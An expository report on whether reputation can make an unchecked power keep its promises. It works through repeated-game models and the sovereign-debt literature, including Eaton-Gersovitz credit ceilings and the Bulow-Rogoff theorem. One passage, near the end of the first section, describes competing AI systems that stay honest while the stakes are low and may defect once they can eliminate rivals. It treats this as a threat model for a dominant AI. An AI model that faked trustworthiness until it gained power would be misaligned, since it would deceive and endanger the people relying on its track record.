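# Reputation as a restraint on a power that has no peers

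## What is the promise, and when would reputation make a ruler keep it?

A party's reputation is what others expect of it because of its past conduct, to the extent that this expectation affects how they treat it. A shop that sells bad fish loses customers, and the fear of losing them helps persuade the owner to sell fresh fish. Economists and political theorists have long asked whether the same mechanism can restrain a ruler. The question matters most when no court can sentence the ruler and no rival can defeat him, because people then have little besides his reputation to make him keep his promises.

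North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, distinguish two ways a ruler can make promises about property believable. The ruler can set a precedent by behaving responsibly for so long that people come to count on it, or accept constraints that prevent a breach. Their own study, of England around the revolution of 1688, is about constraints. They observe that precedent has very seldom worked, mainly because rulers sooner or later ran short of money and broke their agreements. But a ruler that nobody is strong enough to constrain can offer only precedent, so it is worth working out exactly when precedent could be enough.

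Suppose a single power, human or artificial, upholds the rules of a political order. This enforcer promises the communities inside that they may leave and that it will not seize the property they take with them. It has a good reason to make the promise, since people invest less when they think the sovereign may rewrite property rights for its own benefit, and a community that expects to lose its machines and savings on departure will not build up many of either. But this does not by itself give the enforcer a reason to keep the promise. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) quotes Hobbes on the difficulty that whoever performs first has no assurance that the other side will perform afterwards. Here the communities that accept the offer, the leavers, perform first, and by leaving they give up most of whatever hold they had as taxpayers and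 workers. The enforcer must then refrain from seizing their property every year, indefinitely.

### A power without peers

A contender for power needs supporters, who fight in the hope of a reward. Myerson (2019) points out that once the rivals are beaten, the winner may be able to rule without such broad support, and so may be tempted to withhold the reward. Supporters therefore find an absolutist's promises harder to believe, which can give leaders who accept constitutional limits an advantage, but only while there are still rivals to defeat.

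In the extreme case, the contest is over for good. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Two of the powers Bostrom lists are the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and the ability to effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The first power removes rebellion and rival states as restraints. Courts cannot restrain a singleton either, because a court binds a government only if somebody will carry out the judgment against the government's wishes, and there is nobody above a singleton to do that. The second power makes things worse for people who leave, because control over taxes and territory is very close to the power to seize.

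A singleton need not be a tyranny. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine. Such a republic could well have judges, but they would be part of the agency they judged and would restrain it only while its constitution worked. In a world of many states, a badly run state may fall behind its competitors, its neighbours may intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Bostrom argues that none of these outside safeguards would help against a bad singleton.

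Under this definition, a world government with independent space colonies within its reach is not a singleton. Leavers who won real independence nearby would therefore end the singleton, and leavers far beyond its reach would not need its promise. The promise matters to those in between, who run their own affairs but keep their property only as long as the enforcer allows it.

### The arithmetic of keeping faith

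Machiavelli advised that a prudent ruler ought not to keep his word when doing so would be against his interest. Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, opens the chapter with this passage and takes it almost literally. Even if everybody behaves as Machiavelli recommends, people will keep some promises because it is in their interest. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to continue it at every point, with no outsider to rule on violations or award damages. Under the test in Telser (1980), *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, a party stops if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of the gains from continuing.

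To apply the test, economists use a repeated game, a model in which the same kind of dealing recurs, so players can reward or punish today's conduct later. The model includes a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values a benefit one period later relative to the same benefit now. A party that discounts the future at an interest rate r has a discount factor of 1/(1 + r). The model also specifies how the others will react. Usually they follow a trigger strategy, which means they cooperate until the other side cheats, then stop, either for a time or for good. The harshest version, stopping for good, is called the grim strategy.

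Now put numbers on the leavers' problem. Seizing their property would bring the enforcer 100, once. Keeping faith preserves trade worth 6 a year to the enforcer, from next year on. If it seizes, its trading partners stop dealing with it for ever. Write d for the discount factor. The trade that the enforcer would lose is worth

6d + 6d² + 6d³ + … = 6d/(1 − d)

and the promise holds if this is at least 100. Multiplying out gives 6d ≥ 100 − 100d, so d must be at least 100/106, or about 0.943. In terms of interest, the enforcer keeps its word if it discounts the future at 6 per cent a year or less. At a discount factor of 0.90 the trade is worth only 54 and the enforcer seizes; at 0.95 it is worth 114 and the property is safe. More generally, if cheating gains G once and costs c a year from then on, the discount factor must be at least G/(G + c).

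This standard is more demanding than in the usual classroom case. *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen 2005) gives an example in which a cheat gets 10 instead of 5 in one round and then nothing instead of 5 in every later round. A discount factor of 0.5 is enough to keep that player honest. The enforcer needs a higher one because seizing gains it nearly seventeen years' worth of cooperation, while the cheat gains only one round's worth. Even an enforcer that did not discount the future at all would come out ahead by seizing unless its partners stayed away for at least seventeen years, so a short boycott would not deter it.

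A ruler's discount factor can also change. North and Weingast note that early modern rulers repeatedly reneged under the strain of major wars, because a ruler whose survival is in doubt cares much less about next year's loans. In this respect the singleton may be more likely to keep its promise than a Stuart king, because a power that can prevent every threat to itself has no such emergencies and could be very patient.

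The 100 and the 6 can also change. The model closest to the leavers' case is about foreign companies whose host country might confiscate their output. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) starts from the fact that more investment gives the host more to seize now, but also more to gain later by keeping its word. It finds that the company should begin with less than the efficient amount, build up, and delay the host's share of the returns. As the delayed payments come closer, the host has more to lose by reneging, and the company can safely expose more property. Leavers could try something like this by moving out in stages, but not if the whole community leaves at once with everything it owns.

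How much the ruler is able to take matters too. Aldashev and Zanarone (2014), in *Endogenous Enforcement Institutions*, model a ruler who shares a territory with an employer and a worker. Nobody can coerce the ruler. If anyone cheats, all three fall back to low production for ever, which is the strongest punishment available against someone with a monopoly of force. In the version where the ruler does not police contracts, cooperation requires

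(1 + ψ)C ≤ S/r

where C is the cost of the worker's effort, S is the yearly surplus from the work, r is the interest rate, and ψ is the share of incomes that the ruler can grab. If the ruler can grab nothing, the discounted surplus has to cover C once, to stop the employer from withholding the wage. If the ruler can grab everything, it has to cover C twice. A low ψ describes people who can move their wealth abroad, and under a singleton there is no abroad.

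A discount factor above 0.943 makes it possible for the promise to hold, but whether it does depends on what people already expect. A family of results known as the folk theorem shows that when players are patient enough, almost any pattern of conduct can be an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by departing from it alone. Permanent distrust is one such equilibrium. If everyone expects the enforcer to seize, nobody trades with it, so it has no trade to lose and it seizes.

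### Two meanings of reputation

In this literature, "reputation" refers to two different ideas, and the sum above uses only one. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) distinguish them in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, a survey of the theory.

On one reading, a ruler has a good reputation as long as it has not done what triggers the punishment. Everybody knows that the ruler would take the 100 if doing so had no consequences, and that it holds back because of the 6 a year. Mailath and Samuelson observe that the word "reputation" then adds nothing to the mathematics. The game after ten honoured departures is identical to the game before the first, so in this theory an eleventh community has no more reason for confidence than the first had.

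On the other reading, people do not know whether their ruler is an opportunist or a commitment type, which keeps its word whatever it would gain by breaking it, so they treat its conduct as evidence. If the ruler has honoured ten departures, an eleventh community can be more confident that its own will be honoured, and an opportunist may honour departures to look like a commitment type. Rasmusen contrasts a reputation for deciding to be good with a reputation for being good by nature.

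Whether reputation is a trigger or evidence matters when an enforcer seizes the property of one unpopular community and claims special circumstances. If reputation is a trigger, the enforcer loses the other communities' trade only if they already regarded such a seizure as a breach. If reputation is evidence, each community has to judge what sort of ruler would do that and whether the ruler could use the same excuse against that community.

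### What has to be true first

The inequality is reliable only if people see the breach, somebody responds, the response hurts the ruler, and dealings would otherwise have continued.

Some models of reputation assume that everyone learns of a breach, which is hard to arrange in practice. Klein and Leffler suppose that customers pass on news of a cheat at no cost and never forget it. Aldashev and Zanarone suppose that every action is public. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, a study of medieval merchants, accept that reputation can be an effective bond if traders know how others have behaved, but add that keeping everyone in a large community fully informed would be impossibly costly. If there is only an even chance that anyone finds out about the seizure, the expected loss falls from 6 a year to 3, and the discount factor needed for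 the ruler to keep the promise rises from 0.943 to about 0.971. People must also recognise what they see as a breach. Machiavelli thought that no prince had ever lacked a respectable excuse for breaking his word, and a self-enforcing agreement has no third party to reject the excuse.

Somebody then has to respond to the broken promise. A boycott hurts the boycotters too, and Rasmusen asks why they would not just forgive the breach. Sometimes creditors do hold out. In 1988 the Soviet Union paid off a seventy-year-old debt so that the Swiss authorities would not block a new bond issue. The Swiss were free to refuse, and Klein and Leffler assume the same freedom in their model. Their government lets customers choose whom to deal with and makes them pay for the goods they receive, so a firm can defraud its customers but cannot rob them. For leavers, the whole worry is robbery, and the likely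 robber is also the party that would have to protect everyone else's freedom to walk away.

The enforcer must also lose something from the response. Klein and Leffler's main result is that, even when customers communicate perfectly, a firm stays honest only if it earns a continuing premium that it would forfeit by cheating. A firm that just covers its costs loses nothing when its customers leave. So the 6 in the example must be the enforcer's net gain over autarky (living on its own resources), and an enforcer that could make most of the traded goods itself would lose far less. If it could replace five-sixths of the benefit at home, it would lose 1 a year and would need a discount factor of about 0.990 to keep its word.

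Finally, the ruler must expect future dealings in which a good reputation would help. Thomas and Worrall's host country is certain to confiscate if there is only one period, or when it reaches the last one. An end that comes at random weakens the restraint less than one that everybody can foresee. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, raises a related problem for AI systems that compete to expand. Most of them would be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they meant to do later. As the stakes rise, each can expect fewer future dealings, because wiping out the other players becomes possible. A singleton that won such a competition would have built its record while it still needed partners, so that record would be weak evidence of how it would behave now.

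Dealings can also end because the other side has already imposed its punishment. In 1963 the United States suspended aid to Sri Lanka, which had nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of three oil companies the year before. Sri Lanka then nationalised nearly all the rest. Thomas and Worrall remark that it had already lost the aid and had nothing more to lose. The grim strategy has the same weakness. An enforcer that robs one community forfeits its 6 a year and may as well rob the others too, so the 100 has to represent everything it could take from all the leavers within its reach.

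## Can the fear of losing credit make a sovereign pay its debts?

A government that borrows abroad makes a promise much like the enforcer's. The lender hands over the money first and then depends on a borrower it usually cannot force to repay. In *On the contribution of game theory to the study of sovereign debt*, Pitchford and Wright (2013) say the most fundamental question in the theory is why countries ever repay, even though no institution above them enforces repayment.

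Economists have probably studied a sovereign's promise to repay its debts more closely than any other promise that no court can enforce. It is well suited to study because it specifies an amount and a date, which makes a breach fairly easy to see, and because there is a lot of sovereign debt to examine. World Bank figures collected in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1981) show that the long-term debt of 96 developing countries to private lenders rose from 32 billion dollars in 1972 to 161 billion in 1978, counting loans agreed but not yet paid out.

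Lenders have some legal remedies. Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer (2009), in *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default*, point out that states no longer enjoy absolute immunity from suit, though the law still protects a state's creditors much less than a company's. In late 1979 banks seized Iranian balances held abroad. But Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, note that most poor countries hold trivial assets abroad relative to their debts, and that creditors presumably can no longer use armies to collect. That leaves two explanations for repayment. Countries may fear direct sanctions, meaning penalties that do not work through reputation, such as blocked trade, or they may want to be able to borrow again.

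Eaton, Gersovitz and Stiglitz (1986) observe in *The Pure Theory of Country Risk* that a country and its people almost always own more than the government owes, so repayment depends on whether the government prefers to pay. Suppose default brings a penalty worth P and the interest rate is i. The country then repays a loan L only if (1 + i)L is no more than P, so sensible lenders lend no more than P/(1 + i). If there were no penalty, they would lend nothing, and there would be no defaults. The hard part is explaining where P comes from.

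### Borrowing in lean years

Eaton and Gersovitz derive the penalty for default from the country's own need for credit. In the simplest version of their model, a country's income alternates forever between high and low. The country borrows in each bad year and repays in the next good one to keep its consumption even. If it ever refuses to repay, no lender deals with it again, and its consumption rises and falls with its income.

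Suppose a country's income alternates between 15 in good years and 5 in bad ones. It borrows 4 in every bad year and repays 4.44 in the next good year, at 11.1 per cent interest, so it consumes 9 in bad years and 10.56 in good ones. Suppose too that its utility is logarithmic, so that a given percentage change in consumption matters equally whether the country is rich or poor. The rise from 5 to 9 then adds more utility than the fall from 15 to 10.56 takes away. If we ignore discounting, alternating between 15 and 5 is as good for the country as consuming a steady 8.66 a year. Borrowing raises that figure to 9.75, even though interest lowers average consumption by 0.22 a year.

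The temptation comes in a good year, when the 4.44 falls due. Both possible futures repeat every two years, so it is enough to compare one cycle of each. With d for the discount factor, the country repays if

ln 10.56 + d ln 9 ≥ ln 15 + d ln 5

Repaying lowers the sovereign's utility by ln(15/10.56), about 0.351, this year and raises it by ln(9/5), about 0.588, next year. So d must be at least 0.351/0.588, or about 0.60, for repaying to be worthwhile.

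This standard is much easier to meet than the 0.943 in the example of the leavers, because the debtor risks losing something it will soon want badly. Even a government that discounts the future at 65 per cent a year would pay.

The same comparison limits how much anyone can lend. As the loan grows, each further unit of repayment hurts more and each further unit of consumption in a bad year helps less. Eventually the benefit of defaulting equals the cost, and Eaton and Gersovitz call the debt at that point the credit ceiling. For our country with a discount factor of 0.60, the ceiling is about 4. The country would like to borrow 6.6 on the same terms and would be better off if it could, but it cannot credibly promise to repay that much. Lenders cannot solve this by charging a higher rate on the larger loan, because the rate does not matter to a borrower that does not intend to repay.

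### What moves the ceiling

The table shows the ceiling for a few other cases, all with average income of 10, interest of 11.1 per cent and logarithmic utility. The third column shows the loan the country would choose if it had to repay in full the next year.

| Income in good and bad years | Discount factor | Loan the country would choose | Credit ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 5 | 0.50 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
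| 15 and 5 | 0.60 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 15 and 5 | 0.70 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| 16 and 4 | 0.60 | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| 12 and 8 | 0.60 | 3.8 | 0 |

A less patient country wants a larger loan, but lenders can trust it only with a smaller one. The 15-and-5 country cannot borrow at all if its discount factor is below about 0.37.

Income swings matter just as much. A country with incomes of 12 and 8 would still want to borrow 3.8, but losing access to credit would hurt it so little that it would default on any loan unless its discount factor were above 0.74. In this model, lending is safest to the countries that would suffer most without credit.

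Dislike of uneven consumption has a similar effect. With a more risk-averse utility function (minus one divided by consumption), the discount factor needed to support the loan of 4 falls from 0.60 to 0.32. A country indifferent to swings in consumption would never repay, because it would be giving up 4.44 now for the chance to receive 4 later. Eaton and colleagues add that exclusion does more harm when the world interest rate is low, which makes credit a cheap way to smooth consumption, and when the country lacks other ways to smooth it at home.

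The effect of growth is harder to determine. A country that expects to be much richer has a reason to borrow now, but once it is rich it may have only repayments ahead of it, and losing access to credit would then do it little harm. Eaton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to loans for development. When the country has so much capital that another machine would earn only the rate of interest, it no longer needs foreign money and stops paying. Lenders who foresee that date will not make the last loan, so the country has no reason to repay the loan before it, and the same logic rules out every earlier loan. Foreign-owned plant can be safer if it wears out and only foreigners can replace it. But a richer country also trades more and may need more trade credit, so Eaton and Gersovitz leave open whether growth raises or lowers the credit ceiling overall. An enforcer whose own abilities were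 growing quickly would raise the same worry.

The argument so far assumes that income is perfectly predictable and that lenders know the borrower well enough to set a credit ceiling that always prevents default. Real countries can have several bad years in a row, and then repayment falls due when they can least spare the money. More variable income makes exclusion from credit more frightening, but it also makes a country more likely to be desperate when payment is due. Eaton and Gersovitz accept that it could therefore raise or lower the ceiling.

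Lenders can respond to the risk of default by lending very little or charging a premium. They can also postpone repayment until income recovers, if they can tell bad luck from bad management. *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (Grossman and Van Huyck, 1985) models this last possibility. Both sides understand from the start that the borrower may pay less in identifiably bad times. Lenders excuse such a default and deny further credit only after outright repudiation, which never happens in equilibrium.

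A model in which lenders excuse defaults in bad times fits the record better than one in which nobody ever defaults. Aguiar and Amador (2013), in *Sovereign Debt*, cite historical data in which output was on average 1.6 percentage points below trend when a default began. The fit is imperfect, since more than a third of the 169 defaults began with output at or above trend. Lenders must also be able to check the excuse, as they often can with a failed harvest.

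### What the data show

Testing the model is difficult because nobody observes a credit ceiling directly. If a country owes little, lenders may have refused to lend more, or it may not have wanted more. Eaton and Gersovitz therefore assumed that a country's observed debt is the smaller of what it wants to borrow and what lenders will allow. They estimated equations for both amounts jointly, using 81 observations on 45 developing countries in 1970 and 1974. The method also gave the probability that each country was at its ceiling.

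In 56 of the 81 observations, the estimated probability that the country was at its borrowing ceiling was above one half. For India the probability was 1.00 in both years, while for Trinidad and Tobago it was 0.06 and then zero. Countries with more variable exports had higher ceilings, and this estimate was more than three times its standard error. The effects of growth and of the share of imports in income were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Eaton and Gersovitz took the result on exports as support for their theory. They also noted that earlier researchers had found that countries with variable export revenues defaulted less often, but had dismissed this as an anomaly.

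Later evidence goes against this result. Catão and Kapur (2006), in *Volatility and the Debt-Intolerance Paradox*, studied 26 developing countries between 1970 and 2001. They too separated the debt that countries wanted from the debt that lenders allowed, and found that volatility lowered that limit in every estimate they report. More volatile countries also defaulted more. The two studies measure volatility differently, and the later one includes the debt crisis of the 1980s, whereas Eaton and Gersovitz had data from years when few countries were defaulting. In terms of the theory, I think the natural explanation is that the risk of a country being desperate when payment is due outweighs its fear of exclusion from credit.

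Earlier researchers had used countries' histories of default to explain why some can carry so little debt. When Catão and Kapur added economic volatility to the estimates, the share of years a country had spent in default since 1820 no longer helped to predict new defaults. Part of what looks like the effect of a bad reputation may come from an economy that has remained volatile.

Eaton later described the 1981 estimates as capturing, at best, broad relationships that the theory suggests. Adda and Eaton (1998), in *Borrowing with Unobserved Liquidity Constraints*, solved a full model of a borrower facing a hidden ceiling and fitted it to 29 countries from 1973 to 1993. The estimated ceilings range from about 5 to 50 per cent of a country's average income and are lower where income shocks are larger. Slightly under half of the countries were at the ceiling in the 1970s, and about 80 per cent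 were in the mid-1980s. The thesis *LDC Debt Problems and Debt Reschedulings* re-estimated the 1981 model with data for 1977 and 1981 and found countries much less likely to be at the ceiling in those years. The original count of 56 may therefore depend a good deal on the years it covered.

There is fairly good evidence for credit ceilings, but much weaker evidence that fear of losing future loans sets them. Adda and Eaton find higher ceilings in countries that trade more, which we would also expect if governments mainly feared blocked trade. They also report that lending had barely reduced the swings in these countries' spending. Low ceilings could explain this, but many governments were still repaying without getting much of the smoothing that, in the model, is their reason to repay.

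### What exclusion depends on

The threat of autarky works only if the defaulter cannot provide for bad years by itself. Eaton and Gersovitz recognize that a country could hold reserves or build irrigation dams. They reply that creditors may confiscate a defaulter's assets abroad, which could leave it with gold that earns no interest, and that borrowing probably still has advantages. Crawford (1987), in *International Lending, Long-Term Credit Relationships, and Dynamic Contract Theory*, objects that the version of their model with uncertain income arbitrarily rules out saving. Bulow and Rogoff later based their critique of the whole approach on what a defaulter could do with its savings.

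Lenders must also all refuse to lend to a country that has defaulted. In the model they lose nothing by refusing, because competition leaves them no profit on the loan. Eaton and colleagues suggest that lenders might also hold together in practice, because a few large banks deal with one another repeatedly and can punish one that lends anyway, and because outsiders may take the refusal of a country's regular bankers as a warning. But if punishing is costly, a bank will do it only to protect the profits it expects to earn from being known as tough. Those profits are much like the premium that Klein and Leffler's honest firm needs.

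Scattered lenders find it harder. In the 1930s thirteen governments with debts of more than 1.8 billion dollars bought back about a quarter of that debt at the low prices their own defaults had caused. Lenders also need to know how much a country owes in total to tell when it has reached its ceiling. When Zaire defaulted in 1976, its own government was confused about how much it owed and to whom.

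Above all, the sovereign must need what the lenders provide, and a singleton probably would not. It could offset a bad year in one region with a good year in another, which makes it more like the 12-and-8 country than the 15-and-5 one. If it did want 4 in a bad year, it could tax the people who would otherwise have lent the money.

Even where all of this holds, lenders may not carry out a threat of permanent exclusion. Suppose our country has defaulted and, in the next bad year, has 5 to live on and wants to borrow 4 on the old terms. Lenders would gladly make the loan if they thought the country would repay. Both sides would gain by putting the default behind them, and a government that expects this has much less to fear from defaulting. Eaton and colleagues concede that lenders have no obvious way, when they make a loan, to commit to punishing the borrower later.

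Existing creditors may be the least likely to carry out a threat to cut off credit. Crawford discusses a model by Martin Hellwig in which a borrower has reached the limit set by its lender. Cutting the borrower off guarantees a loss, while lending a little more preserves some chance of recovering the earlier loans, so the lender raises the limit. The borrower expects this and spends faster, and in some cases the lender would have done better never to lend.

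The example shows how much the length of the exclusion matters. If lenders forgive the old debt and return after the country has gone through one bad year without a loan, no discount factor below 1 is high enough to make it repay. This is because the defaulter misses one loan but escapes both the repayment it refused and the one that would have followed the missed loan. If lenders stay away for two bad years, a discount factor of about 0.69 is enough, compared with 0.60 if they never return. Grossman and Van Huyck make the general point that letting a sovereign recover its reputation has the same effect as making it less patient, and they note that defaulters have often been able to borrow again soon.

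However, Aguiar and Amador observe that lenders could still deter default if they let the country borrow again on terms that leave it no better off than being shut out of credit. This would avoid the waste of actually shutting it out.

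## Why did Bulow and Rogoff conclude that reputation alone supports no lending?

So far, this report has assumed that a country that defaults must live on whatever it earns each year, 15 in a good year and 5 in a bad one. But if it can save some of the 15 for the next bad year, losing access to credit may do it no harm. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?*, turned this objection into a proof. They concluded that a small country will not repay just to keep its reputation as a good payer, so nobody will lend to it on the basis of that reputation alone.

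Suppose that in one good year the country refuses to repay the 4.44 it owes on its loan of 4, and deposits the money in a foreign bank at the same interest rate of 11.1 per cent. It consumes 10.56 that year, the same as if it had repaid. By the next bad year the deposit has grown to 4.94. The country withdraws it all and consumes 9.94, instead of the 9 it could have consumed with a new loan of 4. In the following good year it deposits another 4.44, which it would otherwise have owed to its lenders. By repeating this cycle, it consumes 0.94 more in every bad year and the same amount in every good year.

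In the model of Eaton and Gersovitz, a discount factor of 0.60 was enough to make this country repay. Once the country can deposit what it owes, no discount factor is high enough, because defaulting leaves it with as much as repaying does in good years and more in bad ones. Lending less does not help either. If the loan were 1, the country could deposit the 1.11 it owed and draw 1.23 a year later. After one missed repayment, it earns interest as a saver instead of paying interest in every cycle.

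### The setting

The theorem assumes a country too small to affect the world interest rate. Bulow and Rogoff thought this was reasonable for the debtors of the 1980s, noting that the fifteen heavily indebted countries named in the Baker plan, an American debt initiative, together produced less than the Tokyo region. The theorem also assumes that investors compete and will accept any deal that earns the market return on average, and that everyone can see the country's income and investment. It assumes only that the government prefers more to less, so it covers patient and impatient governments alike.

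Bulow and Rogoff also assume that the market value of all the country's future income is finite, as it would be if the country were a company with shares. For a country growing at a steady rate, this means that the interest rate is higher than the growth rate. Hellwig and Lorenzoni (2006) point out in *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt* that much depends on this assumption, because it rules out a country that pays its old debts with new loans forever. Such a country would have no reason to default.

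The worst that can happen to a country that defaults in this setting is that nobody ever lends to it again. It can still buy anything it pays for in advance, including bank deposits and insurance policies. Bulow and Rogoff call these cash-in-advance contracts and impose two conditions on them. The expected payout must give exactly the market return, and the country must never owe a further payment. Since the seller already has the money, it doesn't need to trust the country to keep its promises.

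Insurance matters when bad years come at random. Suppose a coin toss each year decides whether the country earns 15 or 5. Lenders have agreed to give it 4 in every bad year, and it has agreed to pay them 4 in every good year. In one good year, the country keeps the 4 it owes and buys a policy that pays out only if the next year is bad. The chance of that is one half and the insurer earns 11.1 per cent on the money over the year, so a fair policy pays 8.89. If the next year is good, the country buys another policy with the 4 it would have owed. If the next year is bad, it collects 8.89, spends 4 on a new policy and has 4.89 left, compared with the 4 the lenders would have given it. Again, the country is never worse off than if it had kept paying the lenders.

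### The proof

The general proof applies the same idea to any loan agreement. From this year on, let W be the market value of the country's income, and D the market value of everything the agreement requires it to pay minus everything it will receive. D cannot be more than W, because the country cannot pay more than it will earn. The ratio D/W therefore has some highest value, k, over the life of the agreement.

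With incomes alternating between 15 and 5, W is about 102.6 and D is 4.44 at the start of a good year, so D/W is 4.33 per cent. At the start of a bad year D is zero, because the loan the country is about to receive is worth exactly as much as the later repayment. So k is 0.0433, and the country reaches it in every good year.

The country now proceeds as follows.

1. It waits until D/W reaches k, and then stops paying.
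2. It opens a savings account and aims to start each year with a balance of kW − D. This is the difference between the largest debt the agreement would ever allow, relative to income, and the debt it would have had that year. At the moment of default the difference is zero, so it needs no money to begin.
3. To keep the balance on target, it has to deposit P − ky each year, where P is the payment the agreement would have required and y is that year's income. If the result is negative, it withdraws that amount.
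4. The balance never falls below zero, because D is never more than kW. The country therefore never needs to borrow, and nobody has to trust it.

The amount in the third step follows from how W and D change. After a year's income arrives, the remaining income is worth W − y, and after that year's payment, the remaining debt is D − P. Both amounts then grow at the rate of interest until the next year. The savings account must therefore contain k(W − y) − (D − P) at the end of the year. It began the year with kW − D, so the difference is P − ky.

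After defaulting, the country deposits ky less than the P it would have paid under the agreement, so it can consume an extra fraction k of its income every year forever. In the example, this adds 0.65 to consumption in good years and 0.22 in bad ones. The country has no reason to default only if k is zero, and then it never owes anything. So D is never positive in equilibrium, which is the first theorem.

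If income is uncertain, the savings account holds insurance policies as well as deposits. The argument also works if the ratio comes close to k without ever reaching it.

The table compares the country's consumption under the plans discussed so far.

| What the country does | Consumption in good years | Consumption in bad years |
|---|---|---|
| Borrows 4 and repays 4.44 | 10.56 | 9.00 |
| Defaults and saves nothing | 15.00 | 5.00 |
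| Defaults and deposits 4.44 | 10.56 | 9.94 |
| Defaults and follows the plan in the proof | 11.21 | 9.22 |
| Defaults and deposits 2.81 | 12.19 | 8.13 |

The last row shows what a government with logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.60 would choose. It is too impatient to deposit the whole 4.44. The proof only requires one plan that beats repaying for every government, even if some governments would prefer a different plan.

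Hellwig and Lorenzoni illustrate the argument with a graph. They plot a country's assets and debts over time, with every amount discounted to the same date, and mark the point where the debt limit is largest. From that point on, they shift the path up so that it starts at zero. The shifted path has the same rises and falls, so it pays for the same consumption, but it never goes below zero. The country can move onto this path by defaulting.

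Lenders can foresee that the country will default when its debt reaches its highest point relative to its income, so they will not let it get that far. But any lower limit becomes the new highest point, and the country would default there as well. A credit line for emergencies fails for the same reason. It must have some limit, or the country could borrow more than it will ever earn. Once the country reaches that limit, it does better to repudiate the debt and save.

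### Debt backed by sanctions

Countries do borrow, and often repay, so if the theorem's assumptions hold, something other than a reputation for repayment must support the lending. The second theorem adds direct sanctions. If lenders can impose a loss on a defaulter each year it remains in default, for instance by obstructing its trade, then D can be no more than the present value of those losses.

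If sanctions would cost our country 0.2 a year for ever, starting in the year of default, their present value is a loss of 2 at an interest rate of 11.1 per cent. The country could then credibly promise to repay at most 2 in a good year, so lenders would lend at most 1.8 in a bad year. To support the loan of 4, the sanctions would have to cost at least 0.44 a year, or 4.4 per cent of the country's average income.

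The proof applies the first one to the debt that exceeds the value of the sanctions. Bulow and Rogoff treat this excess as resting on reputation, and show that the country would repudiate it and save instead. A good record therefore supports no lending beyond what the sanctions already support. Martins-da-Rocha, Phan and Vailakis later found a similar result in *Debt Limits and Credit Bubbles in General Equilibrium*. When defaulters lose a fraction of their income as well as future credit, debt limits equal the present value of the lost income plus a "credit bubble". Bulow and Rogoff's assumption of finite wealth rules out the bubble in their setting.

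Lenders may be unable to collect even as much as the damage their sanctions would do. Blocking a country's trade earns them little or nothing, so they would rather accept part of what they are owed than carry out the threat. *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* treats the outcome as a bargain between the lenders and the country over its export revenue. The lenders get the smallest of three amounts: the damage the sanctions would do, the country's whole gain from trade, and the share the two sides would agree on if they took turns making offers. That share is close to half if they are about equally patient. Bargaining therefore lowers what lenders can collect only when the sanctions are severe. Peruvian officials estimated that getting round sanctions after a total default would cost 10 to 15 per cent of the value of their trade, and with a threat of that size, the damage itself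 would usually set the limit.

In the 1988 draft of their article, Bulow and Rogoff give some historical reasons for favouring sanctions over reputation. They cite two studies that found that a country's access to credit had depended on its trade and national income but apparently not on its record of repayment. They also argue that if only reputation mattered, lenders should be as happy to settle disputes in the debtor's courts as in their own, whereas if lending depends on legal rights, they should insist on their own. But ruling out reputation does not show that sanctions enforce repayment, and Aguiar and Amador describe the evidence that trade sanctions do so as mixed.

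The two explanations also lead to different advice. In the 1980s some people warned that forgiving part of a poor country's debt would harm the country by spoiling its reputation. Bulow and Rogoff thought that a country should persuade its lenders to forgive some of its debt if it could, since it had no such reputation to spoil. They answered the question in their title by writing that "debts which are forgiven will be forgotten."

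### The limits they concede

Bulow and Rogoff allow that a default might damage a country's reputation in other matters, and that fear of this could support some lending. For example, two countries might keep their tariffs low only as long as each behaves well, and a default might start a trade war between them. They reply that the second theorem still applies, with the cost of the trade war in place of the cost of sanctions, so a country that would lose little in a trade war can borrow little.

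This concession matters for the promise to leavers. The theorem covers a reputation for repaying loans that brings only more loans. An enforcer that robbed one community might lose the trust of others in quite different dealings, and the theorem does not measure the value of that trust. Under the theorem, though, we must count only the part of that value that the enforcer could not replace.

The argument also depends on competition among investors, since the defaulter escapes because somebody else will provide whatever its old lenders provided. If the old lenders know its affairs better or can serve it more cheaply, leaving them has a cost. Bulow and Rogoff accept that this could support some debt, but no more than the cost of moving the country's business elsewhere. In the 1988 draft they add that this cost is probably small compared with what most poor countries owe.

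Bulow and Rogoff also consider events that lenders can see but a court cannot verify. No insurer will sell a policy against such an event, so a defaulter might be unable to replace the informal help that lenders used to give. They doubt that this matters much. An informal agreement with many competing lenders works only if all of them can tell when the country has broken it, and it is hard to think of an event that all lenders could see but no contract could cover. Debtors could also insure on world markets against many of the shocks that hurt them, such as changes in interest rates or export prices. But Bulow and Rogoff mention that Mexico seems to have received help after its earthquake in the mid-1980s, and they call for empirical work.

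A shortage of insurance alone does not let reputation support lending. Bloise, Polemarchakis and Vailakis (2021) explain in *Sustainable debt* that a country that cannot insure itself well after a default could not do so before it either. They cite work showing that at a constant interest rate no debt can be sustained, even when the only thing anyone can trade is a single plain bond. Reputation can support lending only if a loan does something for the country that its savings cannot.

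Private information is a more serious gap, and the first theorem does not directly apply to it. Suppose investors can see a country's output but not how much it has invested. If it defaults, they may conclude that it has invested too little and that its future output will be low. An insurer would then charge it more for a policy against low output, which makes default less attractive. Bulow and Rogoff suspected this effect was small, because a government seldom knows much more about its whole economy than its main lenders do. But they left the question to further research.

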